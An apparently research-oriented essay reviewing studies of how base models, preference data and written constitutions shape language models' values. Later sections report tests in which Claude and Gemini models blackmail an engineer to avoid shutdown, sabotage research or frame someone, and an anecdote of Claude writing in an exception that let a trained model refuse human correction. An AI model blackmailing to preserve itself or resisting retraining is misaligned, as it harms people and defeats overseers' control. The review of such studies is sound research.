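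Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, blame contamination, the leaking of test questions into Qwen's pretraining data. They generated arithmetic problems that the model could not have seen. Correct rewards steadily improved its performance on these, while random rewards made training unstable and brought no reliable gain. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also argues that random rewards lead the model to retrieve stored answers.

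In *Exploration vs Exploitation*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) dispute both accounts. Clipping affected at most 0.2% of word fragments in their Qwen runs, and the model often improved when they switched clipping off. They also found gains in a strong model from the Llama family. They think strong models benefit because they produce fewer wrong answers for random rewards to reinforce. The Llama result is weaker evidence against contamination than it seems, because the models used to build that Llama model also show signs of having seen the test.

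According to the survey *Checking the Checkers*, which covers studies published up to September 2026, the question is still open. Other experiments suggest that the training prompts also matter. Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, report that random rewards can help when all the prompts come from a narrow area where the model is already strong, and do damage when the prompts are broad. *Probe with Participation Trophies* found gains on synthetic problems, and leaked test questions cannot explain those gains.

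The same paper also reports an experiment that replaced the training questions with random word fragments. When the prompt still included the instruction to solve a maths problem, the best of 32 runs raised an OLMo 2 model's accuracy from 20.5% to 68.5%. Without the instruction, accuracy never rose above 23%. The instruction contained no answers, but it indicated which of its abilities the model should use, much as "helpful, harmless, and honest" did for the Claude assistant. A tester can measure how much such words contribute by rerunning the no-label control with a vaguer description, such as "Output A is better than Output B".

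## Keeping the data fixed and changing the base model

A no-label control shows only what one base model can produce without raters. To find out whether a different base model would have learned different values from the same raters' answers, a tester trains two reward models on the same comparisons with the same settings, changing only the base model, and asks both the same questions. The difference between the results is the learner dependence, V(D, L′) − V(D, L).

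Raw scores from different reward models aren't comparable. Across the ten public reward models that Christian and colleagues (2025) studied, the average score for the same set of words and fragments ranged from −30.4 to 16.6. How models rank possible answers is easier to compare.

### Exhaustive token search

The "LOVE" and "freedom" results came from exhaustive token search, in which a reward model scores every token (a word or piece of a word) in its vocabulary as a complete answer. That takes about 128,000 scores for a model built on Llama 3 and 256,000 for one built on Gemma 2. The search is certain to find the highest- and lowest-scoring one-token answers, but it is impractical for longer answers, because two-token answers would already need more than 16 billion scores for Llama 3.

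A ranking of 128,000 tokens is hard to interpret by eye, so Christian and colleagues (2026) used word lists that psychologists had compiled and validated. The main one, the Big Two dictionary, lists words about agency (such as "freedom", "success" and "ability") and communion (such as "love", "family" and "friendship"). Many entries are stems like "achiev*", which the researchers completed by hand because automatic completion would turn "win*" into unrelated words such as "winter" and "wing". A second dictionary covers the moral concerns of authority, care, fairness, loyalty and sanctity.

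The researchers also varied the question, combining three adjectives ("greatest", "best", "most good"), three endings ("ever", "of all time", "in the world") and three ways of asking for a single word to make 27 positive questions. They wrote 27 negative ones in the same way, such as "What, in one word, is the worst thing ever?" For each model and question, they recorded the median rank of the words on each list.

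### Ten public reward models

On the positive questions, the six Llama-based models ranked agency words higher than the four Gemma-based models did, and the Gemma-based models ranked communion words higher. On the negative questions, both differences reversed. The reversal is some evidence that the models differ in values, because a model that merely gave high scores to words like "success" would do so on both kinds of question.

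The differences had a Cohen's d of 0.40 to 0.43, meaning the two averages were about 0.4 standard deviations apart. If the results followed bell curves, a random result from the higher group would be higher than one from the lower group about 61% of the time, so the groups overlap a lot. The Llama-based models also leaned toward agency only in comparison with the Gemma-based ones. On average, their ten highest-scoring tokens included more communion words (3.67) than agency words (2.33), while the Gemma-based models had five communion words and no agency words.

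The second dictionary gave less clear results. Gemma-based models ranked care words higher on positive questions and lower on negative ones, as we would expect if the families' values differed. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the family that ranked the words higher on positive questions also ranked them higher on negative ones. That looks more like a general tendency to score certain words high or low.

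In an earlier analysis of the ten models, Christian and colleagues (2025) measured how similar each pair's rankings were and tested what predicted the similarity. Sharing a base model accounted for about 27% of the variance, a figure that the 2026 paper cites. But having the same developer, a similar size or a similar position on RewardBench, a public leaderboard for reward models, also predicted similarity. When they tested all four factors together, leaderboard position accounted for most of the effect, and the base model's contribution was no longer statistically significant at the 5% level. A stepwise analysis did keep the base model in the best-fitting equation, with a coefficient of 0.05 compared with 0.69 for leaderboard position.

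The 27% is therefore not the base model's own share. The public models couldn't be used to isolate that share anyway, because the Gemma-based models were mostly larger than the Llama-based ones. Three of the four Gemma-based models had 27 billion parameters, while none of the Llama-based ones had more than 8 billion.

### Looking for the leaning before reward training

If the leaning comes from the base model, it should exist before anyone adds a scoring layer. Christian and colleagues (2026) took 82 agency and communion nouns that are single tokens in both vocabularies and recorded the probability each base model assigned to them as answers. The instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) and Gemma 2 (2 billion) showed the same split as the reward models, including the reversal on negative questions. The purely pretrained versions showed it too, so it did not start with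 instruction tuning.

Another analysis uses the first section's formula for the ideal result of RLHF. With π(y|x) for the probability of response y to prompt x, and β for 1/λ, it reads

π(y|x) ∝ π_base(y|x) × exp(β r(x, y))

A larger β means a weaker penalty for leaving the base model. (This β is unrelated to the one that measures a person's reliability.) Solving for r gives the reward that would turn one model into another:

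r(x, y) = (1/β) × log(π₂(y|x) / π₁(y|x)) + a constant for each prompt

The difference between Gemma and Llama can therefore be treated as a reward model, and the same token search applied to it. But the raw log ratio gives too much weight to nonsense. A fragment whose probability rises from one in a trillion to one in a billion has a log ratio of 6.9, while a word that goes from 10% to 60% has only 1.8. Christian and colleagues multiply the ratio by the average of the two probabilities, which reduces the fragment's score to almost zero and the word's to 0.63. To check this measure, they fine-tuned Gemma to answer with ten words such as "obedience" and "hierarchy". Those words then had the ten highest scores.

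On the "greatest thing ever" question, the reward that would turn the small Gemma model into the small Llama model is highest for "Freedom". Of the 85,517 tokens the models share, only a formatting mark scores lower than "Love". "Freedom" also scored above "Love" in all 21 pairings of instruction-tuned Gemma 2 and Llama 3 models, with sizes from 1 to 70 billion parameters. The gap generally grew with model size, so there is no sign that larger models would remove it.

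### Training matched pairs

To rule out other differences between the public models, Christian and colleagues trained their own reward models from the instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.2 (3B) and Gemma 2 (2B). They used either the Skywork dataset, with about 77,000 comparisons, or subsets of a larger collection called Unified Feedback. Every run used two passes through its data, the same learning rate and batch size, and low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which trains small added matrices instead of the full set of weights. They saved a copy of each model every 1,000 steps and ran the token search on the copies.

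On Skywork, the gap was widest in the first copy, narrowed over the first four copies, and then stayed roughly constant until training ended at step 9,578. The labels affected both models. Agency words such as "choice" rose and communion words such as "neighbors" fell in the Gemma-based model, while "families" rose and "accuracy" fell in the Llama-based model. The same comparisons brought the two models' rankings closer together but did not make them match, so the learned ranking depended on both the data and the base model.

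The plateau doesn't tell us how far fresh data would have moved them. With 16 comparisons per step, one pass through Skywork takes about 4,800 steps, so the second half of training only repeated comparisons the models had already seen. The runs with different amounts of data are more informative:

| Base models | Comparisons | Gap in agency and communion rankings |
|---|---|---|
| Llama and Gemma | 13,000 to 77,000 | Smaller with more data, but still open |
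| Llama and Gemma | 106,000 | Largely closed |
| Qwen against Llama or Gemma | Up to 106,000 | Still open |
| Llama and Gemma, with extra regularisation | More than 630,000 | Still large |

### How much preference data overrides a base model

In these experiments, the gap between Llama and Gemma closes after roughly 100,000 comparisons. Many preference datasets are smaller, so a developer could easily stop before it closes.

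The survey example suggests how such a gap should shrink. If two learners have different priors that are each worth m answers, then n new answers leave m/(n + m) of the original gap. If 13,000 comparisons halved the gap between two reward models, m would be 13,000, and 106,000 comparisons would leave 11% of the original gap.

The Qwen-based model did not follow this pattern. It leaned towards communion even more than the Gemma-based one, and on Skywork its distance from the other two did not shrink and may have grown. Perhaps the comparisons contained little information about agency and communion, since Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference pairs differ mostly in style. The exception may also be due to chance, since each result comes from a single trained model. The top of the rankings was certainly noisy, so medians over whole word lists are more trustworthy than a few top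 words. After training, the Qwen-based model's five highest-ranked answers included a fragment of "merchantability", a word from software licences, and the Llama-based model's included "groot".

The last row of the table describes the pair from the first section, whose favourites were "LOVE" and "freedom". Yang and colleagues trained them with a regulariser that preserves the base model's ability to generate text, which may also have preserved its leanings. Training the same pair on the same data without the regulariser would show whether it did. Until then, we can't conclude that 630,000 comparisons are generally too few to override a base model.

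Small differences in how a reward model computes its score can matter even when the base model stays the same. *Why Is Your Language Model a Poor Implicit Reward Model?* (Razin et al., 2026) compares reward models that add a scoring layer to a language model with ones that derive the reward from the language model's own probabilities. Even with the same data, loss and language model, the second kind tends to do worse on unfamiliar inputs. A tester who changes the base model should therefore keep the scoring method fixed.

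### Two ways for the base model to influence an assistant

The RLHF formula shows that changing the reward model's base is only half of the experiment. For two responses A and B, it gives

π(B)/π(A) = [π_base(B)/π_base(A)] × exp(β Δr)

where Δr is B's reward minus A's. Suppose the starting model favours A by 9 to 1. Then B becomes the more likely answer only if β Δr exceeds ln 9, or about 2.2. At β Δr = 1, B's probability rises from 10% to just 23%.

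The reward model may lean towards A as well, if it was built on a similar base. Say the raters' comparisons alone would put B 1.5 points ahead, the reward model's inherited leaning takes away half a point, and β is 2. The table gives the probability of B after training:

| Starting model | Reward model without the leaning | Reward model with the leaning |
|---|---|---|
| Treats A and B equally | 95% | 88% |
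| Favours A by 9 to 1 | 69% | 45% |

Either influence alone leaves the raters' choice ahead, but the two together put it behind. Weakening the penalty reduces only the starting model's influence. Weakening it to β = 3 raises B's probability in the last cell to 69%, but as β grows further, the assistant follows the reward model, including any bias the reward model inherited. Christian and colleagues make the same point about proposals to correct bias from the penalty, which leave the reward model's own bias in place.

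A tester can separate the starting model's influence from the reward model's by training each of two starting models against each of two reward models and filling in this table with the results. Christian and colleagues trained reward models but no assistants, so they base their claim that the leaning reaches assistants on the reward rankings and the formula. This test doesn't work for DPO, which has no separate reward model.

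Papers define β differently, so comparing them requires checking its meaning. Bhatia and colleagues use it for the weight of the penalty in PPO, so large values keep an assistant close to its starting model, while large values in the formula above do the opposite.

### Tact and honesty during training

In *Cognitive models can reveal interpretable value trade-offs in language models*, Murthy, Zhao and colleagues (2025) trained assistants in eight runs. The runs covered every combination of two instruction-tuned base models (Qwen2.5 with 7 billion parameters and Llama 3.1 with 8 billion), two preference datasets (UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF) and two algorithms (DPO and PPO).

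To measure values, they used stories in which someone has baked a cake, say, and asks what a speaker thought of it. The model learns the speaker's true opinion, from one to five stars, and picks one of eight remarks, such as "not amazing". A model of polite speech developed for people then explains these choices by three goals:

P(remark) ∝ exp(α × [w₁ × informativeness + w₂ × kindness + w₃ × self-presentation])

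Self-presentation means conveying to the listener a particular balance between honesty and kindness. The formula has the same form as noisy rationality, so this is inverse reinforcement learning applied to a language model instead of a person. As with a person, the inferred weights depend on the assumed model of choice.

The largest changes came in the first quarter of preference training. With both datasets and both algorithms, the Qwen-based assistants put more weight on being informative and less on self-presentation than the Llama-based ones. UltraFeedback, which rewards truthfulness and following instructions, raised the weight on informativeness for both base models, while HH-RLHF raised the weight on kindness. But the two base models did not converge with either dataset. Murthy and colleagues suggest that the base model may matter more than the dataset or the algorithm.

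Their PPO runs are weaker evidence about the datasets than this suggests, because all of them used the same reward model, ArmoRM. The choice of dataset could still affect the preliminary fine-tuning and the prompts, but not the reward. ArmoRM is also built on Llama 3, so the Qwen-based assistants trained against a reward model from another family. The PPO runs therefore mostly test the starting model's influence. One measure, the balance of honesty and kindness that the speaker tries to project, converged to about 0.7 in all four runs, where 1 is purely informative. With DPO, it went almost to 1 for Qwen and stayed lower for Llama. Sharing a reward model may have removed that difference, although the weights on the three goals still differed.

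### Support from cognitive biases

In *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning*, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky (2025) took OLMo-7B and T5-11B, which had only been pretrained, and fine-tuned each on its own instruction dataset and, separately, on the other's, with three random seeds for each combination. They then measured 32 cognitive biases in the resulting models, such as preferring a treatment with a "90% survival rate" to one with a "10% mortality rate".

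When the researchers compared the models on all 32 scores, the models clustered better by base model than by instruction data. The same was true of versions of Llama 2 and Mistral that other developers had fine-tuned on two shared datasets. Random seeds caused some variation, but not enough to explain the pattern.

This design is better than changing only the base model because it measures both influences on one scale. But a bias in judging probabilities is not a value. Instruction datasets are also rarely designed to teach or remove such biases, so a dataset aimed at a particular bias might have had a larger effect.

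### When different base models learn the same opinions

In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) used data that did target specific opinions, and the base model mattered much less. They took survey questions on which two groups of Americans, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They wrote 25 versions of each training question and built datasets in which one group's answers made up anywhere from 0% to 100% of the total. They then trained versions of Llama 3.1, Qwen3 and OLMo 2 that had only been pretrained, each with 7 or 8 billion parameters.

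All three base models followed the mixture and exaggerated it. When a dataset had a modest majority for one group, the resulting model sided with that group even more often. The amount of exaggeration depended more on the training method than on the base model. Each dataset for the party questions had 2,500 examples, far fewer than the 100,000 comparisons that Llama and Gemma needed in Christian and colleagues' experiment.

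The results most likely differ because Liu and colleagues' training examples stated the answer to the question they later asked. General preference data contains little about freedom and love, so the base model has more influence on the answers. On survey questions outside the training data, their models still shifted towards the majority group, but less, and the shift levelled off once one group supplied more than about 70% of the answers.

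The agreement between base models may also be partly superficial. When Liu and colleagues reversed the order of the answer options, the learned preference usually reversed too, so the models had come to favor certain option numbers as well as certain opinions. Three base models could easily learn to favor the same numbers and still differ in their values.

How hard it is to undo an existing leaning also depends on the training method. Liu and colleagues trained Llama models to favour one party, then tried to restore an even balance. Imitation training on a roughly even mixture of answers was enough. With DPO, an even mixture changed the models little, and the most partisan ones needed a clear majority of opposing answers. Some training sequences that included GRPO, a reinforcement learning method, could not restore the balance with any mixture. These leanings came from fine-tuning rather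 than pretraining, but the results show that the number of comparisons needed to override a prior varies.

The post *where do llm values come from* also found large effects of later training in one model family, OLMo 3. It tested the 7-billion-parameter model at each stage on 43,960 questions that each involved a choice between two values. The ranking of 265 values changed markedly during instruction tuning and DPO and much less during reinforcement learning. Two base models can both change a great deal and remain just as far apart, so this result is compatible with inherited leanings. Many of the changes reflected a single tendency, how readily the model refused requests, so they were not 265 independent findings.

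### What else changes with the base model

Replacing Gemma with Llama changes the pretraining text, the architecture, the vocabulary and the number of parameters. In Christian and colleagues' training runs and in Murthy and colleagues' experiment, it also changed an earlier round of alignment training, because the base models were already instruction-tuned. Any of these differences could cause the gap. Pretraining one architecture on two collections of text would isolate the effect of the text, but Itzhak and colleagues consider that too costly to be realistic.

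Starting from purely pretrained models is cheaper and at least removes the earlier raters' influence from the prior. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, the results of imitation training for pretrained and instruction-tuned versions differed by an average of only 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1. The differences were larger with DPO and GRPO, so a tester who trains on preferences should run both versions.

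One-word answers are another weakness, since few people want an assistant's view of the greatest thing ever in a single word. Christian and colleagues (2025) also ran gradient-guided searches for high-scoring longer answers. For the Gemma-based model, the highest-scoring ones still mentioned love and life. But putting bold markers around "LOVE" raised its score from 4.6 to 9.0, so formatting can matter as much as word choice. The reported searches used only the Gemma-based model, so they can't show whether the gap between base models persists in longer answers.

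A tester could check this with matched pairs of full replies. For example, two replies to someone considering a job abroad could have the same length and format, but one could stress independence and the other closeness to family. To compare reward models, the tester could divide each model's difference in scores by the typical spread of its scores. Training each base model with several seeds would also let the tester see whether changing the base model has a larger effect than retraining the same one with a different seed.

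## Testing whether a written constitution changes the model's values

Changing the base model can also change what a constitution means, because the model that applies the principles has to interpret them. A feedback model given the principle "choose the less harmful response" has only the idea of harm it learned in its own training, whereas a human rater's idea of harm comes from outside the training process. The interpretation of a short or vague constitution therefore depends heavily on the feedback model's prior.

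To measure data dependence here, a tester changes the constitution and keeps the learner fixed, including the feedback model.

Suppose a user asks for an opinion on a first novel, and a feedback model has to choose between a frank reply and a flattering one. The invented figures below give the chance that it picks the frank reply:

| Instruction | Model that follows the text | Model that mostly follows its prior |
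|---|---|---|
| Choose the better response | 80% | 80% |
| Choose the more honest response | 99% | 83% |
| Choose the less honest response | 17% | 77% |

Both models usually pick the frank reply with the second instruction, so a developer who tested only that instruction might conclude that the principle caused the choice in both models. The reversed instruction shows the difference. The text shifts the first model's log-odds by 3 points in either direction and the second model's by only 0.2.

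### Four ways to change the text

A tester can swap the constitution for one that other people wrote. This is the most realistic test, but it reveals little if the two texts agree on most things.

Removing principles from the constitution can help show which ones the model would have followed anyway. If the labels stay the same after a principle is removed, they may come from the model's prior or from another principle that overlaps with the removed one.

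Reversing a principle usually has a larger effect, but "choose the less honest response" still relies on the model's own concept of honesty. If the model obeys, this shows that the text determines whether it prefers more or less honest responses, but its concept of honesty may still come from pretraining.

Testing with arbitrary principles, such as preferring green to blue, partly avoids that problem. Pretraining gives a model little reason to prefer either colour, so a consistent preference must come from the constitution. Similarly, only labels or an explicit instruction could teach the taste for sun poems.

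All four tests can start without training a model. The tester has the feedback model label the same pairs of responses under each text and counts how many labels change. If only 2% change, the trained models will probably be very similar, unless the changed labels all concern the value in question. If 30% change and the trained models still behave alike, the constitution's influence was lost during training.

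### Principles from a thousand Americans

Huang, Liao and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, carried out a swap with full training runs. They recruited 1,002 US adults, representative by age, gender, income and region, to propose rules for a chatbot and vote on each other's proposals. The participants submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. After the researchers removed duplicates and unusable entries, 275 statements remained.

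An algorithm sorted the participants into two opinion groups by their votes. The researchers then scored each statement by multiplying the two groups' rates of agreement:

score = P(agree | group 1) × P(agree | group 2)

A statement that 90% of both groups support scores 0.81. If 95% of one group and 40% of the other support it, the score is only 0.38, even if the first group is twice as large and 77% of people therefore agree overall. The cut-off was 0.723, which gave the public constitution 95 distinct ideas, the same number as Anthropic's own constitution at the time (the "standard" one).

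Huang and colleagues trained one model on each constitution and kept everything else the same, including the pretraining data, the human feedback on helpfulness, the prompts and the random seeds.

| Measure | Public constitution | Standard constitution |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Helpfulness (Elo rating from human raters) | 6.0 ± 9.1 | 8.0 ± 9.2 |
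| Harmlessness (Elo rating from human raters) | 0.0 ± 8.9 | 22.0 ± 8.9 |

With a 22-point Elo difference, raters would favour one model in about 53% of comparisons. The direction of the difference is also unclear, because the measure is labelled harmlessness in the paper's text but harmfulness in its table.

The clearest difference was in social bias. The BBQ test uses questions that the context doesn't answer to check whether the model falls back on a stereotype. The model with the public constitution was less biased on all nine dimensions, and the improvement on disability was comparatively large. The public constitution emphasizes responses that suit people with disabilities, while the standard one doesn't. This match is some evidence that the text itself had an effect.

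Nine out of nine is weaker evidence than it seems, because a single habit, such as admitting that the context doesn't settle the question, could lower all nine scores. With only one training run per constitution, we also can't tell how much two runs on the same text would differ.

The two models did not measurably differ in which groups' political opinions they reflected better relative to the others. But the public model's answers were two to three percentage points less representative of every group, from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because it declined more often to give an opinion. So a constitution from the public made the model's answers less like the public's. This may be what people wanted, since someone can hold firm political views and still want an impartial assistant.

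How we interpret the small differences depends on how much the constitutions themselves differed. Huang and colleagues found that the two constitutions shared roughly 50% of their concepts. Seven of the 21 example statements that started the public discussion also came directly from the standard constitution's principles. The scoring rule then filtered out statements that divided the two groups, so it favoured rules that almost everyone accepts. We would therefore expect little shift to the left or right even in a model that followed the public constitution exactly.

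The training prompts may also have hidden some of the public's influence. The researchers trained both models on the same prompts, which were designed to draw out harmful responses, and they say that prompts tailored to the public principles might have worked better. They also left the model to resolve conflicts between principles. If impartiality and kindness conflict, the model's prior determines which one prevails, regardless of who wrote them.

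Some of the models' replies did differ in ways that fit the texts. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, the public model explained why the evidence shows it was real, while the standard model refused to answer. But two of the researchers had written the prompts to bring out differences like this, so the examples don't show how common such differences are.

### One sentence in place of a constitution

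Kundu and colleagues tested an extreme case of shortening a constitution, using only the principle "do what's best for humanity". They had trained one reward model with four principles for each of five traits, such as stated desires for power and self-preservation. A reward model trained with only the general principle discouraged these traits almost as well. It also detected ordinary harmful responses better than a reward model trained on human judgements of helpfulness and harmlessness.

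The general principle doesn't mention power or self-preservation, so the judgement that an AI's desire for them is bad for humanity must have come from elsewhere, most likely the feedback model's pretraining. Any worked examples in its prompt could also have contributed, since the team used such examples with the specific principles.

Only large models could recognise some of these traits, and the ability appeared quite suddenly as size increased. The same sentence in a constitution can therefore give a large model detailed guidance and a small one almost none.

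The sentence may still have had its own effect. The assistant trained with it expressed much less desire for power than one trained with a constitution aimed at conventional harms, although both started from the same partly trained model. The difference could come from the sentence or from the questions used to produce the labels, which also dealt with problematic traits. To isolate the sentence's effect, a tester could have the model label the same pairs again with "choose the better response" and with "do what's worst for humanity". If the first instruction produced nearly the same labels as the original, the words "best for humanity" added little to what the model already favoured.

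Kundu and colleagues also found that detailed constitutions gave finer control over specific harms. We would expect this if a short constitution mostly draws on values the model already has, because a developer who wants something different from its default has to spell it out.

### Reversed and arbitrary preferences

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, included the controls that these experiments lacked. Their method starts with people's choices and works back to a constitution:

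1. A language model looks at each pair of responses and proposes principles that would explain the choice.
2. The algorithm groups similar principles together.
3. It keeps one principle from each group.
4. The model applies each remaining principle to the data, and the algorithm counts the correct and incorrect predictions.
5. The algorithm drops principles that don't help or that rarely apply, and keeps the best few.

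The aim is to find the constitution c, with at most n principles, that maximises

agreement(people's choices, choices of model M when prompted with c)

The formula includes M, so the method finds the text that works best for that particular model. Another model might need different words to make the same choices.

The researchers then compared a default AI judge, which was told to pick the best response, with a constitutional judge, which was told to follow the constitution. They prompted the judges but didn't train them, so the results only concern how models interpret principles, which is the first half of a constitutional method.

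The first tests used three artificial datasets of 30 pairs each. One followed widely accepted rules (prefer truthful, helpful and polite answers), and another reversed those labels. The third followed arbitrary rules: cats over dogs, green over blue, and lemon over raspberry ice cream. With GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge, constitutions clearly improved agreement with the labels on the reversed and arbitrary datasets. On the dataset with accepted rules, agreement was already high without a constitution and stayed high with one, although it varied more between runs.

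The harder test used AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs of responses, each pair judged by four people. The researchers reversed the majority labels, had GPT-4o derive a constitution from 65 pairs, and tested it on 65 others. They later repeated this with 324 pairs for deriving the constitution and 324 for testing it. The last column below shows the score of a judge that always picked the opposite of GPT-4o's default choice.

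| Test pairs with reversed labels | GPT-4o, default | GPT-4o, with constitution | Opposite of default |
|---|---|---|---|
| 65 | 27% | 66% | 73% |
| 324 | 34% | 61% | 66% |

The constitution moved GPT-4o 39 of the 46 points from its default to the exact opposite in the small test and 27 of 32 points in the large one, about 85% of the way in both cases. The score was lower on the larger set because GPT-4o's default choices matched the original labels less often there, not because the constitution had less influence.

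GPT-3.5-Turbo did no better than chance with the same constitutions. A score near 50% is more consistent with a model influenced by both the constitution and its prior than with one that ignored the constitution, because a model that kept its ordinary preferences should score below 50% on reversed labels. GPT-3.5-Turbo had managed to follow reversed principles in the artificial datasets, where each pair depended on a single rule. The researchers also gave one of the reversed constitutions to several Claude models, which followed it better than GPT-3.5-Turbo did but somewhat worse than GPT-4o.

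When the researchers stopped removing duplicate principles, agreement rose on the reversed AlpacaEval labels but fell on the artificial reversed ones. They suspect that repeating a principle reinforces it when it conflicts with a strong prior in the model.

### Why agreement with an ordinary constitution proves little

On the original AlpacaEval labels, the constitutional judges did about as well as the default ones. This result can't show whether the constitution had any influence, because GPT-4o already agreed with people on roughly 73% of pairs and would score about the same whether it followed the text or ignored it. Findeis and colleagues acknowledge this limit and say the score is most useful for constitutions that are unrelated or opposed to a model's existing opinions.

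Most developers want their models to be honest, helpful and polite, and so does nearly everyone whose writing went into pretraining. A model that behaves well after training on a constitution that asks for these traits might have behaved just as well after training on a much vaguer one.

Agreement also doesn't show why people made their choices. Some constitutions the method derived from the original labels included a preference for verbose or redundant responses, which the annotators probably did not apply consciously. Several constitutions can fit the same choices equally well, and the model that proposes the principles influences which one the method finds.

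Findeis and colleagues also ran a small swap test. They derived personal constitutions for two users of Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare chatbots, using 9 comparisons from one user and 12 from the other. Each constitution helped GPT-4o predict its own user's choices but did not work well for the other user's. The researchers had too few comparisons to set any aside for testing, so part of this difference may come from fitting the constitutions to accidental details of those comparisons.

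### Which principles take effect

Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *C3AI*, tested 185 principles one at a time. The set included principles from Anthropic's constitution and the public statements in Huang and colleagues' study. An 8-billion-parameter version of Llama 3 used each principle to choose between two responses in each of 1,800 conversations, and the researchers compared its choices with people's.

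On average, a principle matched people's choices 57.8% of the time, and individual principles averaged only between 51.1% and 62.5%. The three highest-scoring principles were about close caregiving, holistic care and putting loved ones first, which can't be relevant to many conversations with a chatbot. When a principle doesn't apply, the model may use its own idea of a good response, which tends to agree with people anyway. On conversations about helpfulness, one of the highest scores (68.5%) came from "Choose the response that provides the better answer", which lets the model decide almost entirely what "better" means. Running the same test with no principle would show how much of the 57.8% comes from the model's prior.

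Wording a principle positively, such as "most reliable" instead of "least unreliable", raised its odds of matching people's choices by 27%. If a negatively worded principle matched 55% of choices, its positive counterpart would match about 61%.

Kyrychenko and colleagues then trained two models with Anthropic's constitution, one on all 58 principles and one on a selection of 15. For each of the 58 principles, a separate copy of Llama 3 compared the trained models' responses with those of the model they had started from. The table shows how often it preferred the trained model:

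| Principle | Trained on 58 principles | Trained on 15 principles |
|---|---|---|
| Non-aggression | 62.7% | 63.3% |
| Caution about medical advice | 62.0% | 63.3% |
| Friendly response | 25.7% | 23.3% |
| Humanity first | 24.7% | 24.3% |
| Ethical sensitivity | 23.3% | 21.0% |
| Average of all 58 | 45.5% | 45.9% |

The trained models scored slightly worse than the original model when judged by their own constitution. For the 58-principle model, eight of the ten highest-scoring principles were negatively worded and eight of the ten lowest-scoring were positively worded, the reverse of the earlier pattern. The researchers suggest that clear prohibitions are easier for models to follow than abstract ideals.

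That may explain why a principle had no effect, but such a principle would score about 50%. A score near 25% means training moved the responses away from the principle, at least under the Llama judge's interpretation of it. Training did improve other safety results, such as the score for resisting attempts to bypass the model's safeguards, which rose from 44.7% to 58.0% with 58 principles and to 67.9% with 15. A constitution can therefore change a model's behaviour without making the model follow each of its principles.

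Cutting the constitution from 58 principles to 15 hardly changed the scores in the table. The 15 may represent the full set well, as the researchers intended. But both models also learned from the same conversations, which could have produced similar results under many constitutions. Training a third model on 15 arbitrary principles would help distinguish these explanations.

### Training on documents about the constitution

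Anthropic now derives training material from its long constitution, and this material can influence a model through much more than preference labels. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested this approach on older Claude models in *Teaching Claude Why*. In one test, the model plays a fictional AI agent that learns from emails that an engineer is about to shut it down and is having an affair. The test measures how often the model blackmails him.

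Training on documents about the constitution and fictional stories about AIs that behave well cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The stories weren't specifically about blackmail, and the constitution doesn't directly mention such scenarios. In related experiments, the improvements from constitutional documents persisted through later reinforcement learning.

Kutasov and colleagues attribute most of the original misbehaviour to the model's prior from pretraining. Claude 4's safety training consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats. They argue that in an unfamiliar situation, the model treated the prompt as the start of a dramatic story and acted as its pretraining text, including science fiction, suggests an AI would. In a similar test about sabotaging research, the model misbehaved more when the AI in the story had a name other than Claude. Training on stories about well-behaved AIs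 changes the model's prior about AIs directly.

They also compared several kinds of example conversations, using the average rate of misbehaviour in three scenarios (blackmail, sabotaging research and framing someone for a crime):

| Extra training for Claude Sonnet 4 | Misbehaviour |
|---|---|
| None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | About 3% |
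| Advice to people who face dilemmas of their own | About 1% |
| The same advice without a final rewrite | 19% |

In the final rewrite, Claude was shown the relevant section of the constitution and revised each answer to fit it. Leaving this step out removed nearly all of the benefit. That is good evidence that the step matters, but weaker evidence that the constitution's content matters, because a second careful draft could improve an answer whatever text guides it. Kutasov and colleagues raise a similar doubt about the stories, noting that any collection that portrays AI as kind and ethical might be enough.

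A tester could change one debatable point in the constitution, such as whether an assistant should volunteer criticism, regenerate all the training material from the new version, and compare the models trained on each version. If the models differ on that point and little else, their behaviour on that point depends on the text. If both models mainly just become nicer, the constitution may be bringing out a character the model already learned in pretraining.

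### When a model writes the training examples

When another model writes training examples based on a constitution, the examples also reflect that model's prior. Google DeepMind's interpretability team found that some of Gemini's unwanted traits came largely from the "teacher", the model that wrote its fine-tuning examples. Having a different teacher answer certain small sets of prompts removed two traits, confusion about the date and blackmail in a test scenario, but dropping those prompts from the training data did not. A tester should therefore also keep the constitution fixed and change the teacher.

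Sometimes the teacher's influence is visible in the text. Lundqvist (2026), in *Ryan Lundqvist's Shortform*, describes asking Claude Opus 5.5 to prepare documents that would teach a model to accept human correction even in extreme cases. Claude's instructions for writing them included an exception he had not requested, which let a model decline to carry out changes it found abhorrent. After training, the model still never consented to objectionable retraining, although the technique had worked for other beliefs. This is one user's anecdote, and the exception may not have caused the failure. But if he had not read the instructions, he could have attributed the result to the trained model's prior, even though the training text differed from what he intended.

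### Whether the training carries over to new situations

A constitution may change a model's values only in situations like those it was trained on. Kutasov and colleagues found that training directly on dilemmas similar to those in the test reduced misbehaviour to about 1% with enough data, but improved results on a broader set of audits much less. Training on conversations that gave advice produced better results on those audits with 3 million tokens, compared with about 85 million for the dilemmas.

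Even models trained on constitutional documents gave different answers when asked what Claude thinks and what "you" think, as did Claude Opus 4.5, a later production model. A model can learn facts about a character called Claude without fully adopting that character's values, so a tester who asks only about Claude will overestimate how much the constitution has changed the model's values.

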